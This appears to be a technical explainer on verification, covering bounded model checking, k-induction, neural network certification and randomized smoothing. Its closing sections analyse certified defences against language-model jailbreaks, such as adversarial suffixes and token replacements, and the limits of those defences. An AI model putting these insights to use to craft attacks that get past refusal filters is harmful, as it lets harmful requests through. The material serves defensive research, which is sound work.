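Checking time can rise steeply with the number of steps. Biere and colleagues checked whether a circuit that lets several users take turns with a shared resource eventually grants every request. For fifteen users, one solver took 27 seconds to rule out counterexamples of length 5 and 33 minutes for length 10. They had no limit on how long a counterexample could be, so they acknowledged that they had not fully verified the circuit. An older method, which covers runs of any length, took about five and a half hours for eight users and didn't finish within ten hours for nine.

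### When a finite check covers every run

If the counter instead goes from 4 back to 0, it cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A check to depth 4 therefore covers every state the counter can reach, and if it finds no violation, the counter will never reach 6.

The original counter also passes at depth 4, so the solver returns the same result for a counter that will fail and one that never will. A pass is a proof about runs of any length only if we also know that the counter resets.

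Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call a number of steps a **completeness threshold** if the absence of violations within that many steps implies that the property holds for runs of any length. For the counter that resets, 4 is a completeness threshold for "never 6". For the original counter, 6 is a threshold but 4 is not. Every finite system has a completeness threshold for every property of this kind, but someone still has to find the number.

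Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether the system satisfies the property. If the system satisfies it, the smallest threshold is 0, because the conclusion is true without any check. If the system violates it, the smallest threshold is the length of the shortest violation. The smallest threshold is therefore 0 for the resetting counter and 6 for the original. A smallest threshold above 0 means that the system fails, and if it is 0, checking the initial states is enough to decide whether the system fails.

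Engineers therefore settle for a larger threshold that they can calculate from the layout of states and transitions, without considering which states are bad.

### Diameter and recurrence diameter

For a property of the form "never p", the **diameter** is a completeness threshold. The diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest paths from each state to every other state it can reach. If the system can reach a bad state, it can do so by a shortest path, so a check to this depth will find the violation. The resetting counter has a diameter of 4, counting only the states it can reach.

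The threshold for "eventually p" is the **recurrence diameter**, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. The diameter isn't enough because a violation is a run that avoids p forever, and such a run need not take the shortest path anywhere. Any path longer than the recurrence diameter must return to an earlier state. If it has avoided p up to then, the system could repeat the same loop forever and never reach p. So if "eventually p" is true of a finite system, every run reaches p within a number of steps equal to the recurrence diameter.

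A checker looks for such loops directly. In an example from Biere and colleagues, a three-bit register should shift its bits and feed in a 0 at each step, so that it is empty after three steps, but it feeds in a 1 by mistake. The state 111 then leads back to itself, and this one-step loop proves that the register may never become empty.

The two diameters can differ greatly even in a simple system. For example, a progress meter might start at 0 and jump at each step to any higher whole number up to 100, where it stays. Every higher number is one step away, so the diameter is 1, and one step is enough to check any claim that the meter never shows a certain value. But the slowest run goes up by 1 each time, so the recurrence diameter is 100, and a check that the meter eventually reaches 100 must cover 100 steps.

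*Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that the recurrence diameter can be exponentially larger than the diameter, in terms of the number of variables that describe a state. Both are hard to compute when the system is given as a circuit or a program instead of a list of states. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for finding the diameter essentially have to compute the set of all reachable states. Someone who has that set can look for a bad state in it without knowing the diameter.

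How useful these methods are depends on the system. A 64-bit counter takes 2^64 − 1 steps, about 18 billion billion, to reach its last value, and no solver can unroll that many. Clarke and colleagues describe counters as the main cause of extremely long loop-free paths in hardware. Designs without counters are much easier to check. In one set of circuits, about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20.

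Some distributed algorithms, which let several computers agree on a result even if some of them fail, are easier still. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports that published algorithms in which the computers move in lockstep have diameters of only 1 to 8. The method it describes tries candidate numbers and uses a solver to check whether each is a valid bound on the diameter. Once it finds a valid bound, checking at most eight steps covers runs of any length.

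### Eventually, promptly, or by a deadline

If "eventually p" holds in every run of a finite system, there is always one bound on the number of steps that holds for all runs. More complicated properties may have no such bound. Suppose a device stays silent for any number of steps, may then beep once, and is silent forever after that. Every run eventually reaches a point from which the device is silent for good, but no number k bounds when this happens in all runs, because the beep may come at step k + 1.

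*Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) studies **prompt-eventually**, written F_p, an operator for requirements that rule this out. For a given k, the formula F_p q is true at position i of a run if q holds somewhere between positions i and i + k. A system satisfies the formula if a single k works for all of its runs. Plain "eventually" allows a different waiting time for each run, so the two operators again differ in the order of "for all" and "there exists".

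The same difference can appear within a single run. If a warning light flashes after gaps of 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, it will always flash again eventually, but no single k limits every wait, so it isn't prompt.

A prompt guarantee requires a single bound k to cover every wait, which is stronger than allowing each wait its own bound, but it still claims only that k exists and doesn't specify its value. If the longest wait is 60 steps, the deadline "within 50 steps" is false, but the prompt guarantee is true because k = 60 works. It would also be true if the longest wait were a million steps.

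Jacobs and colleagues wanted results for systems with any number of processes, such as programs that take turns reading and writing shared data. They assume that the scheduler lets each process move at least once every b steps, and k may depend on b. For several classes of systems, they prove that there is a **cutoff**, a number of processes such that a system of that size satisfies a prompt property if and only if every larger system does. However, their definition also lets k depend on the number of processes, so the guaranteed wait may grow as the system does, and a k calculated for five processes may not hold for 1,000.

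### Proving it by induction

When the diameter is out of reach, a proof may be able to do without it. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published one such method, **k-induction**, in 2000. It proves that a system never enters a bad state by checking two things:

- **Base case:** the first k states of every run are good.
- **Step case:** whenever k states in a row are good, the next one is good too. The k states can start anywhere, including at a state that the system never actually reaches.

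If both hold, the first k states are good, so the next one is good, and so is the one after that, without end.

We can apply this to the resetting counter, where 4 leads to 0 and every other value behaves as before. With k = 1 the step case fails, because 5 is a good state and leads to 6. This is a false alarm, since the counter never reaches 5. With k = 2, a violation would need a good state that leads to 5, followed by 5 and then 6. Only 4 led to 5, and it now leads to 0, so the step case holds. The base case also holds, because the first two states, 0 and 1, are good. So k = 2 is enough to prove that the counter never reaches 6, although the diameter is 4.

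If the unreachable state 5 could also lead to itself, however, the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, 6 would break the step case for every k. The usual remedy is to require the k states to be all different. Even then, as Clarke and colleagues point out, k may have to be as large as the completeness threshold in the worst case, and the method works only for properties that reduce to "something bad never happens".

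### Loops in software

Programs rarely have a convenient diameter, because their inputs can be of any size. In checkers such as CBMC and ESBMC, the user instead picks a maximum input size S and a maximum depth D (Reinhard, 2024, *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*). For a program that sorts lists, the tool checks runs of up to D steps on every list of up to S elements. It will miss a bug that appears only with a longer list or a longer run.

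An **unwinding assertion** tests whether a loop was unrolled enough times. The checker replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and, after the last copy, asserts that the loop has finished. If the solver finds a run that violates this assertion, there were too few copies. If no run can violate it, the copies cover every pass through the loop for the allowed inputs.

Suppose a loop handles one ledger entry per pass, and ledgers have at most 480 entries. The unwinding assertion, which states that no run needs another pass, holds with 480 copies of the loop body and fails with 479. When the assertion holds, it proves a stated bound on the number of passes. If the user leaves it out, the tool may ignore runs that need more passes, and "no errors found" then applies only to the shorter runs.

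An engineer can check a step bound even for an agent that contains a language model. Unrolling a large language model into a formula is impractical, but the engineer can allow the model's output to be anything and check the ordinary program around it. A bound proved this way holds whatever the model outputs. Since the output could always call for another action, the proof succeeds only if the surrounding program makes the loop end, for instance by enforcing a step limit.

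### One array size that settles all the others

A bounded check of software can miss a bug if the bound is too small, although people often justify such checks by the idea that bugs show up on small inputs. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) give an example in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*. An array of size s has positions 0 to s − 1. The program runs i from 0 to s − 2 and reads position i + 2. For sizes 0 and 1 the loop never starts, so a check of those sizes finds nothing. At size 2 the program reads position 2, which is outside the array.

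They then work out which sizes would have been enough. Consider every program that runs i from L to s − R and reads position i + Z, where L, R and Z are constants.

1. If s is less than L + R, the loop never runs and nothing can go wrong.
2. If s is at least L + R, the lowest position that the program reads is L + Z. This is outside the array if L + Z < 0.
3. The highest position is s − R + Z. This is outside the array if s − R + Z ≥ s, which simplifies to Z ≥ R.

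Neither error condition depends on the size s, so if the program is safe for one size that makes the loop run, it is safe for all sizes. In the faulty program, Z and R are both 2, so it fails at every size from 2 upwards. The completeness threshold here is a set of inputs to check instead of a number of steps.

*Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs, 2023) applies this to a bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring elements and swaps those in the wrong order. With the constants in its example, checking arrays of size 2 proves that the program never reads or writes outside the array, whatever the array's size, but not that the program sorts correctly.

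Checking only one array size also leaves more time to check other data structures. Suppose the rest of the program uses a list, and the checker can only manage arrays and lists of up to ten elements. If it has to check only one array size, it might manage lists of up to fifteen elements. The guarantee would then cover every array size, but only lists of up to fifteen elements. So far the researchers have derived these thresholds by hand, for programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory.

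### Neural networks in a control loop

A neural network that steers a car or flies a drone is also a program, so one could try a software checker on its code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading checkers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so more than one in five verdicts were wrong. Although the tools have improved over the years, they couldn't reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

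Engineers who need an answer today mostly use specialised tools, which treat the network as a mathematical function and usually ignore rounding errors. The network and the physical system form a loop in which the network receives the state and outputs an action, and the action changes the state the network receives next. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the problem with a time step δ and a horizon of T steps, so a proof covers T × δ seconds. It also specifies which states are unsafe at each step.

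In adaptive cruise control, a standard test problem for these tools, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in total. The following car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. This network is tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters.

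The tools can't follow each starting state separately, because there are infinitely many. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the usual approach. The tool starts with a region that contains all the initial states, often a box, and calculates a new region that must contain every state the system could reach in one step. Repeating this gives a region for each step up to the horizon. The method is sound, meaning that if none of the regions touches an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

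But the regions are usually larger than they need to be, and the excess can build up. Suppose x is a car's position relative to the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller corrects half of it, so the new position is x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, its true range after one step is −0.5 to 0.5. A crude tool might calculate the ranges of x and 0.5x separately and then subtract one from the other, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, and the crude tool's range is about ±58. If the edge of the road is at ±3, the crude check fails at the third step, although the car is safe.

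Better tools keep track of how the quantities depend on each other, which would remove the error in this example. But real networks and vehicles are nonlinear, so some excess remains. Adding more state variables also makes the regions much harder to calculate. To reduce this difficulty, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backwards, calculating which states could lead to a given region, and reports that combining forward and backward calculation performs better.

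### Safe for five seconds

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) objects that the automatic tools usually guarantee safety only for a bounded time, and that their performance gets worse quickly as the horizon or the system grows. A car that is provably safe for five seconds may crash in the sixth. A bounded guarantee is sometimes enough, as when a drone's landing takes at most a minute and the proof covers the whole minute, but driving on a motorway has no natural end point.

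The alternative is to find an **invariant**, a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe ones, and that no step can leave. In the lane example, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant because one step takes every x in it to a value between −0.5 and 0.5. The car therefore never leaves the range, and the proof only has to check one step. This is k-induction with k = 1, applied to the claim "x is between −1 and 1" instead of the weaker claim "the car is on the road".

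Checking an invariant can be much easier than checking a long series of regions, because errors have no time to build up. The crude tool would still fail here, because its range of −1.5 to 1.5 doesn't fit inside the original one. The hard part is finding a suitable set, which can take an expert a long time for a complicated system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification* favours doing such proofs in an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step.

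### Networks as proofs

Researchers have also trained neural networks to find the proof. The network represents a **certificate**, an object that proves the property if it passes a solver's check. It is separate from the system under test. It can be as unreliable as any other network, because nobody uses it as proof until the solver has checked it for every possible state.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to verify hardware using a learned **ranking function**. According to the paper, even a small circuit module can take days to verify, so engineers often settle for checking a bounded number of steps. A neural network learns to give each state a number that never rises as the circuit runs, and that drops whenever the circuit is in a state that would have to recur forever for the property to fail. The number can't drop forever, so the property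 holds. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to invariants.

One example is a circuit with a six-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each tick of the clock. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b comes on at 60. The property to prove is that a stays on until b comes on, and that b does come on. The rank starts at 61 and drops by 1 with every tick, so the solver can prove the property for unlimited time by checking only single steps.

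The certificate also bounds the waiting time. The rank starts at 61, can't go below 0, and drops by at least 1 on every tick spent waiting for b, so b must come on within 61 ticks. The actual maximum is 60. Anyone with a valid certificate of this kind can compute a bound on the waiting time by subtracting the lowest possible rank from the highest starting rank.

The 2025 method searches for a certificate by training a network on a few example states, then using a solver to look for a state where the network fails. It adds that state to the examples and retrains the network, repeating until the solver finds no more failures. The team compared the method with three established hardware checkers on 634 tasks from eleven circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The table gives the number of tasks each tool completed.

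| Type of property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The neural method completed 554 tasks in total, slightly more than the 540 completed by nuXmv, the best of the other tools, but it was much faster on liveness tasks. It needed less than 7 seconds per task to complete as many of them as nuXmv did in five hours. It had no such advantage on safety tasks, and all 16 safety tasks it missed came from a single design that the other tools handled completely.

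Giacobbe and colleagues describe the circuits as textbook-level designs and say that more research is needed to see whether the method scales to other work. The method also doesn't yet handle procedure calls, dynamic data structures, or variable-length arrays, all of which are common in ordinary software.

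## Checking how far an input can change before the output does

People can often fool an image classifier with changes too small to see. A **certified radius** is a distance within which no change to an input can change the output, as shown by proof or to a stated confidence. Almost every input has some positive radius, as explained earlier, so a guarantee's usefulness depends on how large a radius someone can certify.

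### A radius needs a distance

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers mostly use two ways of measuring how far apart two images are:

- The **ℓ∞ distance** is the largest change to any single number. A radius of 8/255 lets every number in the image change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- The **ℓ2 distance** is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

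In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand.

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii aren't interchangeable. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) covers some changes that an ℓ2 radius of 1 doesn't. A vendor's promise of "a radius of 0.5" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distance.

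A certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certified radius guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius. Researchers therefore report **certified accuracy** at a radius r, the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Attacks give an upper limit and proofs a lower one

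The true radius of an input is its distance from the nearest input with a different output. If an attack finds an altered image 0.9 away from the original that the classifier labels differently, the true radius is at most 0.9. If a proof shows that every image within 0.4 of the original gets the same label, the true radius is at least 0.4. Better attacks can lower the upper bound and better proofs can raise the lower bound, until the two meet.

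A failed attack changes neither figure. It shows that one search procedure, with one budget, found nothing, and a different search may still succeed. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defences proposed for image classifiers. Surviving every attack tried is useful test evidence, but it doesn't establish a radius within which the output can't change.

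Some verifiers are **complete**, meaning that, given enough time, they either prove any proposed radius or produce a counterexample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with such a verifier could find the radius by repeated halving. In the example above, the next query would be 0.65, and either answer would halve the gap between 0.4 and 0.9. Ten queries would shrink the gap to about 0.0005, but each query can be extremely slow.

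### Dividing the margin by the slope

The proof that needs the least computation uses the margin, the top label's lead over the runner-up. If the margin is 3 and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance the input moves, it can't reach zero until the input has moved 3/2 = 1.5 units, which is the certified radius.

The number 2 is a **Lipschitz constant**, an upper limit on how steeply a function can change anywhere. It's easy to apply to the wrong function. Often an engineer knows a limit L on how fast the whole list of scores changes, measured in ℓ2 distance. The margin can change faster, because one score can rise while another falls, so the engineer has to divide the margin by √2 × L instead of L. If the 2 in the example limits the whole list of scores, the certified radius is only about 1.06.

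For a network of simple layers, multiplying the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. If each of twenty layers can double a change, this L is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than 0.00001. The true slope may be far lower, since no single change to the input is likely to be amplified by the maximum amount at every layer.

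Engineers can avoid this by building each layer so that it never enlarges a change, which makes the product 1, and training the network to produce large margins under that restriction. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same picture. The standard network starts with a margin of 10.2 but loses it within a distance of about 0.07, while the restricted network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless we also know the slope.

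The restriction lowers accuracy, most noticeably on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that classifiers usually sort into 1,000 categories. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best results of this kind in *LipNeXt*, using networks with two billion parameters. One network had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, and an accuracy of 57.0% on unaltered images. Another, trained for a radius of 1, had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and an accuracy of 41.0% on unaltered images.

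This method mostly doesn't work on language models as they stand. They are usually transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there's no limit on how steeply the output can change. Researchers have designed replacement layers with a known limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

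### Pushing bounds through a network

**Bound propagation** starts with the set of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range each number in the network can take. It resembles the method for control loops in the previous section, but it goes through the layers of one network instead of through time. If the margin is positive over the whole final range, the radius is verified.

A small network shows how the versions of this method differ. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the result if it's positive, or 0 otherwise:

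- a = max(0, x + y)
- b = max(0, x − y)
- margin = 2.5 − a − b

At the input x = 0, y = 0, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 2.5. Does the answer stay the same if x and y can each change by up to 1?

**Intervals.** Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This lower limit is negative, so it doesn't prove that the margin stays positive. The calculation allows a and b to be 2 at the same time, but a can be 2 only if y = 1, and b only if y = −1.

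**Linear bounds.** We can give each neuron an upper bound that depends on x and y, instead of a plain range. For x + y between −2 and 2, a is at most (x + y + 2)/2, and likewise b is at most (x − y + 2)/2. When we add these bounds, y cancels, so a + b is at most x + 2, which is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is tighter than the bound from plain ranges but doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

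**Branching.** Each neuron is either on, with a positive sum, or off. Within each combination the margin is a simple formula:

| Neurons that are on | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2.5 − 2x | 0.5 |
| only a | 2.5 − x − y | 0.5 |
| only b | 2.5 − x + y | 0.5 |
| neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The margin never falls below 0.5, so the answer can't change. The same calculations with a general radius r give a margin of at least 2.5 − 4r with intervals, 2.5 − 3r with linear bounds, and 2.5 − 2r with branching. Intervals therefore certify any radius below 0.625, linear bounds any below 0.83, and branching any below 1.25. All three methods are sound, but only branching gets the true radius, which is 1.25 because the margin is zero at x = 1.25, y = 0.

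The number of combinations doubles with each undecided neuron, from four for two neurons to about 10^30 for 100. No known method avoids this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete for networks of this common type. Practical tools use linear bounds first and branch only on neurons that are still undecided. They discard a whole group of combinations as soon as the bounds settle the result for that group.

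### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition compares these tools on the same networks and the same hardware budget. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing soon leads to a negative score.

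α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, won again in 2026. In the main track it settled 3,164 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. A newcomer called Vibecheck came close with 3,108. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", which means that they had an AI system write the code.

Soundness varied among the tools. Ladner and colleagues count the answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: none from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from the unfinished tool that came last. A method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of bugs in its program or rounding errors (covered in a later section).

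The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are harder to verify, so the designers of the competition's two image transformers gave them only two or three layers each. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Time limits also affect the published radii. One set of tests used six networks trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks had the same basic design, one wider than the other, and faced an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255:

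| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

This test can't establish which network is more robust, because a timeout doesn't show whether an image is safe. The wide network seems less robust, but if every image that timed out is safe, its robust accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The test shows only which network is easier to verify. A buyer who compares certified accuracies should also ask how many images timed out.

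### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in 2019, which works for a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier around the old one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the old classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

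Suppose the top answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

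We can see why from the old classifier that would be easiest to fool, which has a flat decision boundary directly in the attacker's path. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. An attacker who moves the image less than that towards the boundary leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, so the vote doesn't change. No other boundary compatible with p = 0.99 loses votes faster. The formula gives the exact radius for the flat boundary, so it can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

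### How the sampling budget caps the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. If the limit was above one half, they put it into the formula. Otherwise, they issued no certificate.

The number of copies limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same answer. A probability slightly below 1 could also have produced this result by luck, so at 99.9% confidence the data support only p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. (The next section explains limits of this kind.) Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, no image can get a certified radius above 3.81σ.

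With σ = 0.25, the cap on the certified radius is about 0.95, so a radius of 1 can't be certified however well the classifier performs. Raising the cap from 3.81σ to 5σ would require about 24 million noisy copies of the input, all classified the same way. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and at the same speed the larger sample would take more than seven hours.

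More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. The 2019 ImageNet results show the trade-off, with the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Three years later, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before classification. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, built on that method by choosing a separate noise level for each image. Their proof requires the chosen level to stay the same throughout the certified region, so they smooth the choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two resulting radii, and the two chances of error add up. They report gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii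 of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation.

Smoothing still has higher certified accuracy than the slope method at larger radii. At radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and each takes a single run of the network.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for smoothing almost tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. A radius found this way is guaranteed only if the calculation bounds the approximation error.

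The certificate applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed system uses a finite number. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system gave no answer for 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can deliberately make the vote close. The system then rarely gives a wrong answer, but it may often give none, which could also be a failure in a car.

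### Counting edits to a prompt

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so researchers measure the difference between two inputs by counting the characters or tokens added or changed, rather than by pixel distance. They usually check whether a filter still flags a harmful request and whether the model still refuses it. A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a model to comply when it should refuse, often because an attacker has added text found by an automated search.

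**Erase-and-check**, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives an exact guarantee against added text. Suppose an attacker may append up to 20 tokens to a harmful request. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the defence will also block it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

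The radius here is the length of added text, and the guarantee assumes only that the filter recognises the original request. A developer can measure how often it does with an ordinary test, without simulating an attacker. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings of the request.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. Suffixes of up to 20 tokens need 21 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, a 100-token prompt containing up to 5 of them needs about 79 million. Each extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks block about 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the checked versions of a prompt are similar and the errors overlap, so the figure should be lower.

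In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on a model with eight billion parameters. The defense reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 12.4%, while the response time rose from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds.

### SmoothLLM and a more realistic assumption

SmoothLLM, one of the defences in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, adapts smoothing to text. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most responses are harmless, it returns a harmless one.

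The defence's original guarantee assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more characters of the attacker's text have changed. From this, one can calculate how likely a random change is to hit k of those characters, and then how likely most of the copies are to be safe. The result is a probability that the defence succeeds against attacks that break easily. Unlike a radius, it doesn't cover all prompts within some distance.

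Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that it failed. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate levelled off above zero. The paper's fitted curve for one set of results never falls below 1.3%, and another never falls below 4.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a weaker one. An attack is (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. A single altered copy is then safe with probability at least

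(1 − ε) × (probability that at least k changes hit the attacker's text).

In the paper's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them the attacker's, and SmoothLLM changes 24. The fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6, so the paper sets ε = 0.05. At least 6 of the 24 changes fall in the attacker's text about 97.8% of the time, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 92.9%. For a target 95% chance that the defence succeeds, the paper recommends ten copies, but by its formula three copies already give 98.6%, and ten give more than 99.99%.

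These figures are too optimistic, because ε comes from a success rate pooled over many attack prompts, but the formula needs a value that holds for each prompt. Suppose 5% of attack prompts survive almost any random change and the other 95% survive none. The pooled rate is 5%, as in the worked case. But voting doesn't help against the 5%, since most of their copies succeed, so the defence works against only 95% of attack prompts however many copies it uses. To use the formula, a developer would need to know how the success rate varies from prompt to prompt.

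The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their curves may not apply to other attacks and models. The defence requires N model calls per prompt, and its random typos also make the model less accurate. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced the same attack's success rate to 3.5%, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 74.3%.

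### A token certificate that fails its own proof

Cheng and colleagues propose hiding tokens instead of misspelling them. Their system shows the model a random subset of the user's tokens, hides the rest, and repeats this with new random subsets. A majority vote across the runs decides whether to refuse. Cheng and colleagues also retrain the model to handle the missing tokens. The attacker may replace any r of the user's tokens but can't change the developer's instructions.

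Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the r replaced tokens. Such a selection gives the model the same input as it would with the original prompt. At worst, every other selection switches from the top answer to the other answer, so the top answer loses 1 − ρ of the vote and the other gains as much. The top answer therefore stays the same if its original lead is more than 2(1 − ρ).

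The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem states a weaker one, that the lead has to exceed only 1 − 2ρ. The theorem is false. Suppose the system keeps 70% of the tokens, and the model complies when it receives one particular token and refuses otherwise. On the original prompt, every vote is to refuse, so the lead is 1. If the attacker replaces another token with that one, ρ is 0.3 and the theorem requires the lead to exceed only 0.4. But 70% of the selections now include the token, so the majority vote is to comply.

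With the correct condition, ρ has to be more than one half, because no lead can exceed 1. The system therefore has to hide more than half of the tokens to certify even one replacement. The table compares the largest radius the proof could support if the vote were unanimous to the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report. The last column is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

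| Share of tokens kept | Largest provable radius | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 tokens | 28 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

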